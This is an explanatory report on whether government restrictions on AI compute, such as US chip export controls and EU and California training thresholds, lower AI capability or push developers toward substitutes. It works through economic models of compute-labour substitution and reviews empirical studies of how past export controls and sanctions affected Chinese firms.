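# Do AI compute restrictions lower capability or shift effort to substitutes?

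## What compute restrictions limit and what can replace it

Compute restrictions are government rules that limit the computing power available for artificial intelligence (AI), or that attach legal duties to using large amounts of it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. Both policies are based on the fact that the most capable models have needed enormous amounts of computing power, which comes from chips that only a few companies make. Whether such rules make AI less capable depends on how developers respond. A company that cannot buy the best chips can buy weaker ones, rent chips abroad or find methods that need fewer operations, and each option makes up for part of the lost computing power.

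### Compute, chips and algorithms

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and rate chips in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to the car's speed.

Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce a model from a very large body of data. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers or acts. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, so its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A chip shortage therefore limits both the models a company can build and the number of customers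 it can serve.

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), whose processors carry out many calculations in parallel. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor feed it data, and a manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Data centres link thousands of these units into clusters, and the design of the cluster also affects performance, as MERICS, a research institute that studies China, notes in *Semiconductors*. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. A government can restrict the finished chip, the memory or the machines that make either. Analysts often add up mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents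 (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated processing power, but this unit ignores memory.

Hardware is only half of the sum. Better methods reach the same performance with fewer operations, and this algorithmic efficiency multiplies whatever hardware a developer has:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a control leaves a developer with 25 of its 100 units of compute, and its engineers then double their efficiency, raising its effective compute to 50. The developer has recovered 25 of the 75 units it lost, so the offset share, the fraction of the loss that substitutes replace, is one third. The same doubling would give a competitor that kept all its chips another 100 units. A method that everyone learns raises everyone's effective compute without changing the ratio between them.

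Researchers measure a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to give the same benefit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that many techniques applied after the main training run have a gain of 5, and some have a gain of more than 20.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It gave military uses as the main reason (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied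 by the bit length of the numbers involved, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives 4,800. Because both conditions had to hold, Nvidia could comply by selling China the A800 and H800, close copies of its A100 and H100 that exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed condition and added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a much slower processor than the H100 but keeps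 fast memory and so suits inference. On 2 December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

The government then tightened its controls and later loosened them. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August the bureau approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. On 8 December President Trump announced that China could buy the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000, and memory bandwidth below a second limit, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of a given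 chip to China may not exceed half of that chip's shipments to US customers.

Nvidia did eventually sell licensed chips to China. On its 17 November 2026 earnings call, it reported $2.4 billion of these sales in its latest quarter but said it had stopped shipping the chips (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The day before the call, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had filed a rule on remote access, the renting of computing power in another country's data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

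These reversals changed the gap between the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, the B300, and the best one Nvidia could legally export. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that under the 2022 criteria, the B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best legal export. The ratio was 23.6 when the H20 was the best legal export, and approval of the H200 brought it back to 3.54. These ratios compare single chips, but a buyer can make up for a weaker chip by buying more of them, so what matters to that buyer is the price of processing. That gap was smaller. A dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much processing as a dollar spent on H20s, and 2.57 times as much as a dollar spent on H200s. Chip controls therefore work in part like a steep tax on compute. The comparison assumes perfect enforcement and no rival supplier.

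### Thresholds and caps on training

Training rules instead impose duties on developers whose training compute passes a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, test the model, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26. It requires developers above the threshold to report critical safety incidents and the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. The laws differ in what they count towards total training compute.

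These rules set training thresholds. A developer that exceeds a threshold takes on duties but may still train a model of any size. A training cap would prohibit runs above a set amount of compute, but caps exist only in proposals. Some of the schemes surveyed in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* include an upper tier at which development stops, with exceptions for a multinational safety consortium or for developers with strong evidence that a run is safe.

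Developers have more reason to seek substitutes for compute under a cap than under a threshold that triggers compliance requirements. A company facing a threshold weighs the cost of compliance against the disadvantages of staying below it. For a firm that can afford a 10^26 FLOP training run, paperwork and testing are probably a minor expense, so it has little reason to redesign its methods. A cap prohibits larger runs no matter what a developer would pay, so a developer who wants a better model has to build it with compute below the limit.

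### The available substitutes

The table lists the main substitutes. Export controls may restrict the inputs in the first column, and a threshold or cap may also restrict training compute.

| Input restricted | Substitute | What the substitute costs | How fast it can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Weaker chips that the rules allow | More units, electricity and networking for the same work | Quickly, within licence limits and the seller's supply |
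| Advanced chips | Stockpiles bought before a rule takes effect | Money tied up early, in chips that age | Quickly before the rule, not at all afterwards |
| Advanced chips | Domestic chips | Lower performance, subsidies, rewriting of software | Over years, as factories and equipment allow |
| Advanced chips | Smuggled chips | Payments to middlemen, risk of prosecution | In months, until enforcement catches up |
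| Advanced chips | Remote access | Rent, and dependence on another country's rules | As fast as data centres abroad open and obtain chips |
| HBM | Domestic memory | Older generations with less bandwidth | Over years |
| Chipmaking equipment | Older machines that pattern each layer several times; domestic tools | Extra production steps | Over years; tools can take years to get from testing to volume production |
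| Training compute | More efficient algorithms | Researchers' time, and compute for experiments | Steadily; older estimates put the gain at a doubling every nine months |
| Training compute | More inference compute | Extra operations for every answer | At once, up to the number of chips at hand |
| Training compute | Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs | Access to the other model | Quickly, but only once a stronger model is available |

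Some substitutes help against one kind of restriction but not another. Using more compute for inference can get around a rule that counts only training compute, but it helps much less against an export control, because inference runs on the same scarce chips. Domestic chip production can replace the chips an export control blocks, but it does nothing for a company under a training cap.

The scale of a substitute matters as much as its existence, and China could design a respectable AI chip well before it could make enough of them. The best chip of 2025 from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was only slightly weaker than Nvidia's H200. But Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's that year and was expected to fall to 2.2% by 2027.

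### Three meanings of reduced capability

People who argue about whether controls "work" often have different outcomes in mind. One is that the restricted developer's models can do less at a given date than they otherwise would. This outcome is the relevant one if the capability itself is dangerous, such as help with building a biological weapon, because the harm does not depend on who is ahead. Another is that the developer reaches the same capability later, which gives others time to prepare defences. The third is a wider gap between the developer and a rival.

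US officials have mostly spoken of the last two. The 2022 controls reflected an aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", in the words of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) listed "slowing" China's development of advanced AI as a primary objective.

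A compute control's effect can be measured as a lower level of effective compute or as a delay in reaching the same level, and the two measures can give very different impressions. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a control leaves a developer with a fraction *s* of what it would have had, the delay in years is ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*). The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At fourfold growth, losing half its compute sets a developer back six months. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every nine months, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and the same loss sets the developer back less than four months. These figures assume that growth resumes at its old rate after the cut. If a control slows growth, the delay keeps getting longer.

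The gap can change even when the other two measures do not. Suppose the world makes 100 chips a year and two countries, A and B, each buy 50. A control then bars B from buying, and A buys all 100. B replaces its 50 with domestic chips that it would not otherwise have built. B's absolute level has not fallen and B has lost no time, so the control failed by those measures, but A now has twice B's compute instead of the same amount. This example assumes that chip supply is slow to expand. That is a real concern in practice, and the January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers.

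Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Britain's early restrictions on exporting textile machinery failed to stop the technology from reaching Europe and the United States, and they doubt that today's performance gap will last. The British example is a good argument against expecting restrictions to have a permanent effect, but a weaker one against using them to cause delay. Judging a policy of delay would require knowing how long the machinery took to spread.

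### Shifts that a restriction did not cause

Some of the growth in Chinese chip production after US export controls would have happened without them, so only the extra growth caused by the controls belongs in the offset share. In 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, China adopted a national plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Its state investment vehicle, the "Big Fund", has put more than 686 billion yuan into the industry since then, according to MERICS. The controls probably did add something, since MERICS also says that US sanctions made the effort more urgent, and the fund's largest round came in May 2024.

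Ordinary technical progress also makes it hard to tell what the restrictions caused. Algorithms improve even at companies with unlimited access to chips, so a Chinese model that needs less compute than last year's is weak evidence that scarcity made its developers inventive. The evidence is stronger when a new method addresses a limit that the restriction created. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and changed how it split up the computation to cope with the slow links between them. The links were slow only because of the 2022 rule, so the restriction very likely led to this redesign.

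The opposite error is to credit a US control with a fall in chip purchases that it did not cause. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for their market, according to the Congressional Research Service. In late February 2026, more than two months after President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Nvidia had still sold none to China, according to a US enforcement official's testimony to Congress reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

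## Economic models of how far other inputs can replace compute

A developer that loses chips still has its researchers, and the loss hurts less if their work can stand in for the missing hardware. Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a production function, a formula for the output a firm gets from any mix of inputs. Most work on AI uses a version with a constant elasticity of substitution:

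F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In AI research, *K* is the compute a company uses for experiments, *L* is the labour of its researchers, and *F* is the research effort the two produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other, and ρ is σ converted for use in the formula. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one holds back the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

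### A 90% cut in compute

Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input, weighted equally, so its research effort is also 1. A restriction then removes 90% of its compute.

| σ | Fall in research effort | Labour needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 54% | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 | 68% | 10 times as much |
| 0.7 | 76% | No amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 89% | No amount is enough |

The value of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses it as a possible guide to AI. When σ is below 1, research effort cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K, however many people the company hires. After the 90% cut, this limit is about half the original effort at σ = 0.7 and 11% of it at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.7, a company could in principle make up for a smaller loss of 75% by hiring, but at σ =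 0.1 it could not make up for a loss of 8%.

The weight given to compute matters about as much as the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up roughly two thirds of research spending at a leading AI company. With that weight and σ = 1, the same cut lowers research effort by 78%, and restoring it takes 100 times the labour. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used a weight of only 0.20, with which research effort falls by 37% and restoring it takes 1.8 times the labour. They based their figure on payrolls across US research and development organisations, so the higher weight is probably more accurate for a company that trains large models.

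### Estimates from AI companies

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimated σ from 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 and found values close to 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first estimate for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress on a fixed stock of hardware, which also depends on σ.

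Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices, since the slope of that relationship is σ if companies minimise their costs. One specification gave 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes, and the other gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

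The two specifications define the compute input differently. The first counts raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages while the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Buyers behave this way when they can replace a more expensive input with a cheaper one, so the estimated σ is above 1. The second counts near-frontier experiments, which are test runs comparable in scale to the company's largest training runs. The largest training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, so they evidently found them hard to replace, and the estimated σ is near zero.

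The right choice of input depends on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* calls this question a key crux. If they do carry over, a developer short of chips can learn most of what it needs from small experiments. Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments cannot be a strict bottleneck. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress does not seem to have slowed. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but a weaker one against a value such as 0.5, because research staffs grew over the same period and could have partly compensated for the drop in experiments.

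The data are too thin to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. The ratio comes from press reports about OpenAI's 2024 budget, which the research group Epoch AI summarises as $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. In the second specification, this assumption holds one of the two inputs, the number of near-frontier experiments, constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Unless headcount moved with relative prices, the estimate would come out near zero whatever the true elasticity was. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

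Later evidence makes the ratio look doubtful. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, also Chinese. The rest, mostly experiments and generating training data, therefore cost between three and nine times as much as the final runs. A constant error in the ratio would drop out of the slope, but a ratio that drifted as companies grew would bias both estimates. These figures cover only one period per company, so they can't show whether the ratio drifted.

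The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced compute. They describe the results as "qualitatively similar", but the two values are on opposite sides of 1. With only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which both economists also worked on, calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". It suggests that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute their research teams get, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone collects this evidence, a σ of about 1 is a reasonable working value, with a wide margin on either side.

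### From research effort to capability

The production function describes research effort, which affects a model's capability in two steps. Research effort determines how fast algorithms improve, and better algorithms combine with training compute to produce a more capable model. A compute restriction affects both steps because it reduces the number of chips available for experiments and for the final training run.

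In a rough calculation, most of the first year's loss in effective compute comes directly from the missing chips rather than from slower research. The calculation assumes that a developer's algorithmic efficiency would triple in a year without the restriction, that the rate of improvement is proportional to research effort, and that the developer relies entirely on its own ideas. After a 90% cut in compute, efficiency grows 1.7-fold over the year if σ is 2.58 and 1.1-fold if σ is 0.1. Combined with the tenfold loss of training compute, this leaves effective compute about 18 times lower than it would have been if σ is 2.58, and 27 times lower if σ is 0.1. The value of σ becomes more important over time as the effects of slower research accumulate.

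Few developers rely on their own ideas alone, however. A company that follows others can read their papers, study their models and skip experiments they have already run. OpenAI's final runs took less than a tenth of its research and development compute spending in 2024, so a follower with the same budget could in principle lose 90% of it and still afford the final runs if it gave up nearly all its experiments. If followers work this way, final runs should take a larger share of their compute than of OpenAI's. Denain and Wu found a larger share at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai, and consider three companies too few to settle the question.

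Research labour also increasingly includes AI systems. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI was reporting by July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. AI researchers run on chips, so a chip restriction also reduces the labour that could replace chips. If AI did all the research, a 90% cut in chips would reduce both inputs by 90%, and the production function would give a 90% fall in research effort at any value of σ. People can reduce this loss only where they can still do the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI labour replacing human labour, but it leaves out limits on experimental compute, so it cannot show how far more AI labour would make up for a chip shortage.

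### Short-run and long-run substitution

A laboratory that loses most of its chips in one month still has the staff, software and research plans it chose for a larger supply. It can cancel its least useful experiments at once, but hiring takes longer, and redesigning its training methods may take longer still. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) therefore tend to be higher over long periods than over short ones. To explain this, Forethought cites the economist Charles Jones, who suggested that firms gradually invent production methods suited to the inputs they have in abundance.

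In the worked example, raising σ from 0.7 to 1 reduces the loss of research effort only from 76% to 68%. However, ten times the labour would then restore the original effort, whereas at 0.7 no amount could. The higher long-run value matters more to a government that wants a lasting reduction than to one that wants a delay of a year or two, which gets most of its effect before such adjustments are complete. Jones's explanation concerns economies in which capital was growing, though, and may not apply to a sudden loss of equipment.

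Restrictions also change which inventions are worth pursuing. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, firms put more effort into inventions that save it, which economists call induced innovation. If a training run costs a company $10 million, a method that halves the compute required saves $5 million. If a restriction triples the price of compute and the company still wants the same run, the method saves $15 million.

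A company facing a higher compute price may not want the same training run. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and other inputs, is above 1, the company cuts its compute use so much that compute takes a smaller share of its budget, leaving less spending for a compute-saving method to reduce. If σ is below 1, compute takes a larger share. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to invent ways around a restriction when existing methods are the poorest substitutes for compute. But inventing them requires experiments that use compute, so the restriction also makes better methods harder to find.

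### Calculating the offset share

The offset share compares three amounts of effective compute at the same date:

offset share = (E_actual − E_no response) / (E_no restriction − E_no response)

E_actual is what the developer has under the restriction, including its gains from substitutes. E_no response is what it would have had under the restriction if it had carried on as before. E_no restriction is what it would have had without the restriction.

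The developer in the earlier example has 25 of its 100 units of compute left. Ordinary progress would have doubled its algorithmic efficiency over the next year, but the shortage leads its engineers to triple it, so it ends the year with 75 units of effective compute. It would have had 200 without the restriction, and 50 with the restriction but no special effort. The special effort therefore recovers 25 of the 150 units lost, an offset share of 17%. An observer who compared the 75 units with the original 100 would put the recovery at two thirds (50 of the 75 units lost), because they would count ordinary progress as a response to the restriction.

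A study that measures each substitute separately and adds the results will understate their joint effect. Suppose the developer also obtains 15 units of domestic chips because of the restriction. At ordinary efficiency, these chips alone would offset 20% of the loss, and the better algorithms alone offset 17%. Together they bring effective compute to 120 and offset 47% of the loss, more than the sum of the two, because the new algorithms also run on the new chips.

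The size of the offset also depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that scores on a broad index of AI capabilities have risen in nearly equal steps with each multiplication of training compute. On that view logarithms suit the comparison better:

share of delay recovered = ln(E_actual / E_no response) / ln(E_no restriction / E_no response)

By this measure, the better algorithms alone recover 29% of the delay, and algorithms and chips together recover 63%. Both scales are valid, but comparing estimates across them requires converting them to the same scale.

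The same calculation works for research effort. If the company in the worked example responds to its 90% cut by hiring 50% more researchers, it offsets about a third of its lost effort at σ = 2.58, a tenth at σ = 1 and practically nothing at σ = 0.1. In real cases, researchers can observe only E_actual, and even that is usually an estimate. The other two amounts are counterfactual, so the credibility of any offset share depends on how researchers estimate them.

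### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of an efficiency gain available to all developers. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. They cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the level a developer can reach with a given budget, and the developers with the largest budgets use it to reach levels nobody has reached before.

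Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a restricted developer has 25, and a capability requires 120 units of effective compute. After one doubling of efficiency, the leader has 200 units of effective compute and acquires the capability. The restricted developer needs three doublings to acquire it, by which time the leader has 800. If efficiency doubles every nine months, the restriction delays the restricted developer by 18 months but doesn't prevent it from acquiring the capability. The leader still has four times as much effective compute.

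This result depends on simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues relax later in their paper. They first assume that developers keep their spending constant, benefit equally from efficiency gains and use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and have become more secretive about their methods, both of which widen the gap. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2's design and training in some detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Public release of a model's parameters narrows the gap, because developers can then use a model they could not have afforded to train.

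The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance above a certain level has little extra value. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which further gains were worth little to the leaders and everyone else could catch up. In a task like that, a compute restriction can only delay a rival. Where a small advantage decides the outcome, as in algorithmic trading, the leader may keep most of the benefit even when its models are only slightly better.

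## Statistical studies of firms and trade under export controls

Calculating an offset share requires an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. Economists often estimate this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose firms that lost access to a product filed 10 patents a year before a rule and 16 after it, while similar firms that kept access went from 10 to 13. The estimated effect of the rule is 3 extra patents a year, not 6, because the firms that kept access also gained 3. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Researchers can check that the groups moved together in earlier years, but they can't rule out that something else affected one group at the same time as the rule. They also need a comparison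 group that the rule doesn't affect. If the rule harms both groups, the estimated harm will be too small.

### A 2007 rule on goods with military uses

The most convincing study of this kind, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a US rule that predates the chip controls by 15 years. In July 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security drafted restrictions on exports to China of 77 product categories with both civilian and military uses. After public comments, it reviewed each product's military value, how much of it US firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. It then dropped 18 categories and, from June 2007, restricted the other 59, including semiconductors. The study compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. It followed about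 10,400 firms until 2013.

The rule made US exporters liable if they should have known that a product would serve a military purpose, and many stopped selling to customers they had doubts about. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison firms. Imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so suppliers elsewhere did not fill the gap.

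The affected firms instead increased their spending on research and development (R&D) by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, again relative to the comparison firms. Applications in technologies related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1%. The increase began within two years and lasted until the end of the data. The number of applications that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose. Since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on anything already known abroad, so the rise in grants is evidence that the firms were not simply copying foreign inventions.

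Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese companies that supplied the restricted kinds of goods to the affected firms. These suppliers' patent applications in related technologies rose by 361%, or 0.07 per supplier per year, which means that 100 suppliers went from filing about two a year to about nine. The estimate may also exaggerate the effect, because the list of suppliers comes from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that learned to make a restricted product after 2007, and won customers that way, would count as a supplier from the start.

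The main results for importers also have weaknesses. The bureau did not choose the 18 dropped products at random, and firms that imported goods of greater military value might have increased their research anyway, for instance because the Chinese government wanted more of it. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research history. Patenting still rose in this comparison, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The affected firms' sales also fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%, so by 2013 the extra research had not fully made up for the lost inputs.

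### From buying chips to buying the machines that make them

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) examines four sets of US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment that took effect between June 2020 and November 2023. The three economists, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collected data on monthly exports of 32 categories of chip-industry products from the United States, the EU, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of unrestricted products to China.

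US exports of the restricted chip categories to China fell by 21.6%, though this estimate is uncertain because chance alone would produce one this large in 5 to 10% of cases. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of about 4% would have had the same effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a much larger effect, with processing power costing at least two and a half times as much on the best legal exports. The two results are compatible because customs categories combine AI chips with ordinary chips that the rules never restricted. Taiwanese factories also make Nvidia's chips, so a lost Nvidia sale may appear in Taiwan's trade figures rather than US ones. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 25.8%.

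The larger effect was on chipmaking equipment. The other six exporters' sales to China in the restricted equipment categories rose by 66.2%, or about $11 billion a year. Exports from the EU rose by 139%, from Singapore by 94% and from Japan by 65%, while Taiwan's fell by 37.7%. The increase became clear only about eight months after the rules took effect. Equipment exports from the United States showed no significant change, so Chinese buyers bought more machines in total rather than simply switching from American ones to European and Japanese ones.

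Chinese imports of finished chips and of chipmaking equipment followed similar paths until 2022. In the second half of that year chip imports fell sharply, and they stayed low into 2024 while equipment imports climbed. This pattern suggests that China was replacing some chip purchases with purchases of equipment to make chips. A chipmaking machine can help produce chips for years, but the buyer must first install it in a factory, combine it with many others and learn to run the whole process. Equipment imports therefore offset almost none of the lost compute in the year they arrive, though they may offset much more later, depending on what Chinese factories produce with them.

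This buying may also have been a response to controls on chipmaking equipment that the Netherlands and Japan introduced during 2023, since Chinese firms had good reason to order before these took effect. The timing fits, because eight months after the October 2022 rules was mid-2023. China's total equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier, and growth then eased during 2024. Stockpiled machines still add to future production, but if firms were only buying early, imports will later fall below their normal level and the annual increase cannot be projected into the future.

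China's industrial policy could have raised equipment imports even without the US rules, because some of the chip factories that the state was already financing needed machines in these years. Bonnet and colleagues can't fully remove this influence. Controlling for China's demand for each product in each month would also absorb the effect of the US rules, which vary by country, product and month. They could control only for demand for broader groups of products, which lowers the estimated rise in equipment exports from 66% to 37%. The lower estimate is still highly significant and is probably safer to use.

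Customs categories also don't show which machines China bought. The most advanced circuit-printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Chinese customers who could not buy these reportedly ordered more of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Factories can make advanced chips with the older machines by patterning each layer several times, but they also use them to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Trade figures alone therefore cannot show how much of the new equipment will be used to make AI chips.

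### Sanctions on named companies

The United States also restricts exports to particular companies. Organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology, and officials apply a presumption of denial to most Chinese firms on it. These sanctions cover far more than computing, and most research on them concerns companies sanctioned before the October 2022 chip controls.

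*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identified 182 sanctioned Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database. It compared firms sanctioned from 2013 to 2019 with unsanctioned firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. After a firm was sanctioned, its patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to the comparison group. When patents were weighted by later citations, the fall was 14.0%. The sanctioned firms therefore seem to have produced fewer and less important inventions.

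The whole decline came from firms that had worked with inventors in the United States before the sanctions. Sanctioned firms without such partners filed more patents than the comparison group. After the sanctions, sanctioned firms overall had fewer American co-inventors per patent and more from advanced Asian economies. Cao and colleagues conclude that lost collaboration was the main cause of the decline. That is plausible, but firms with American co-inventors probably also bought more American components and sold more abroad, and losing those supplies and sales may also have reduced their patenting.

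Unsanctioned Chinese companies working in the same technologies as the sanctioned ones also patented slightly less. Some of these companies may be in the comparison group, in which case the true effect on sanctioned firms is larger than 9.9%. Cao and colleagues also used patent citations to trace effects across technology fields. Patenting fell in fields that built on the sanctioned technologies and rose modestly in fields whose inventions the sanctioned technologies used. This rise resembles the supplier effect in the 2007 study, although citations between patents differ from sales between companies.

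In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) of MITRE, an American research organisation, studied company accounts from 2012 to 2024 instead of patents. They found that sanctions reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, with no significant effect on solvency, the ability to cover long-term debts. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth.

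Survivorship bias weakens the result on solvency. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough financial data to study, and each had to have reported for at least three years after the sanctions, so the sample excludes any company that collapsed within a year or two. The revenue losses may also overstate the harm, because a sanctioned company can move its business to a new affiliate that is not on the list. Its own accounts would then show a collapse even though the business continued. Albertson and colleagues could not observe such moves. The firms they studied were also fairly small, with an average of about 640 employees before the sanctions, so the results may not apply to a company as large as Huawei.

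Several other studies found that sanctions increased innovation. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, followed companies on the Chinese stock market from 2017 to 2022. After being sanctioned, companies filed more patent applications than unsanctioned ones, mainly where competition was fierce or production costs were high. Zhang and colleagues treat the sanctions as a random shock because companies can hardly predict them, but US officials choose firms whose technology worries them, and those firms may already have been on course to patent more.

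Zhang and colleagues also report a rise in R&D as a share of revenue, but this share can rise even when a company spends less on research. Suppose a firm with revenue of 100 spends 10 on R&D. If its revenue falls by 58%, as in the MITRE study, and it cuts R&D to 6, the share rises from 10% to 14%. The rise in patent applications does not have this problem.

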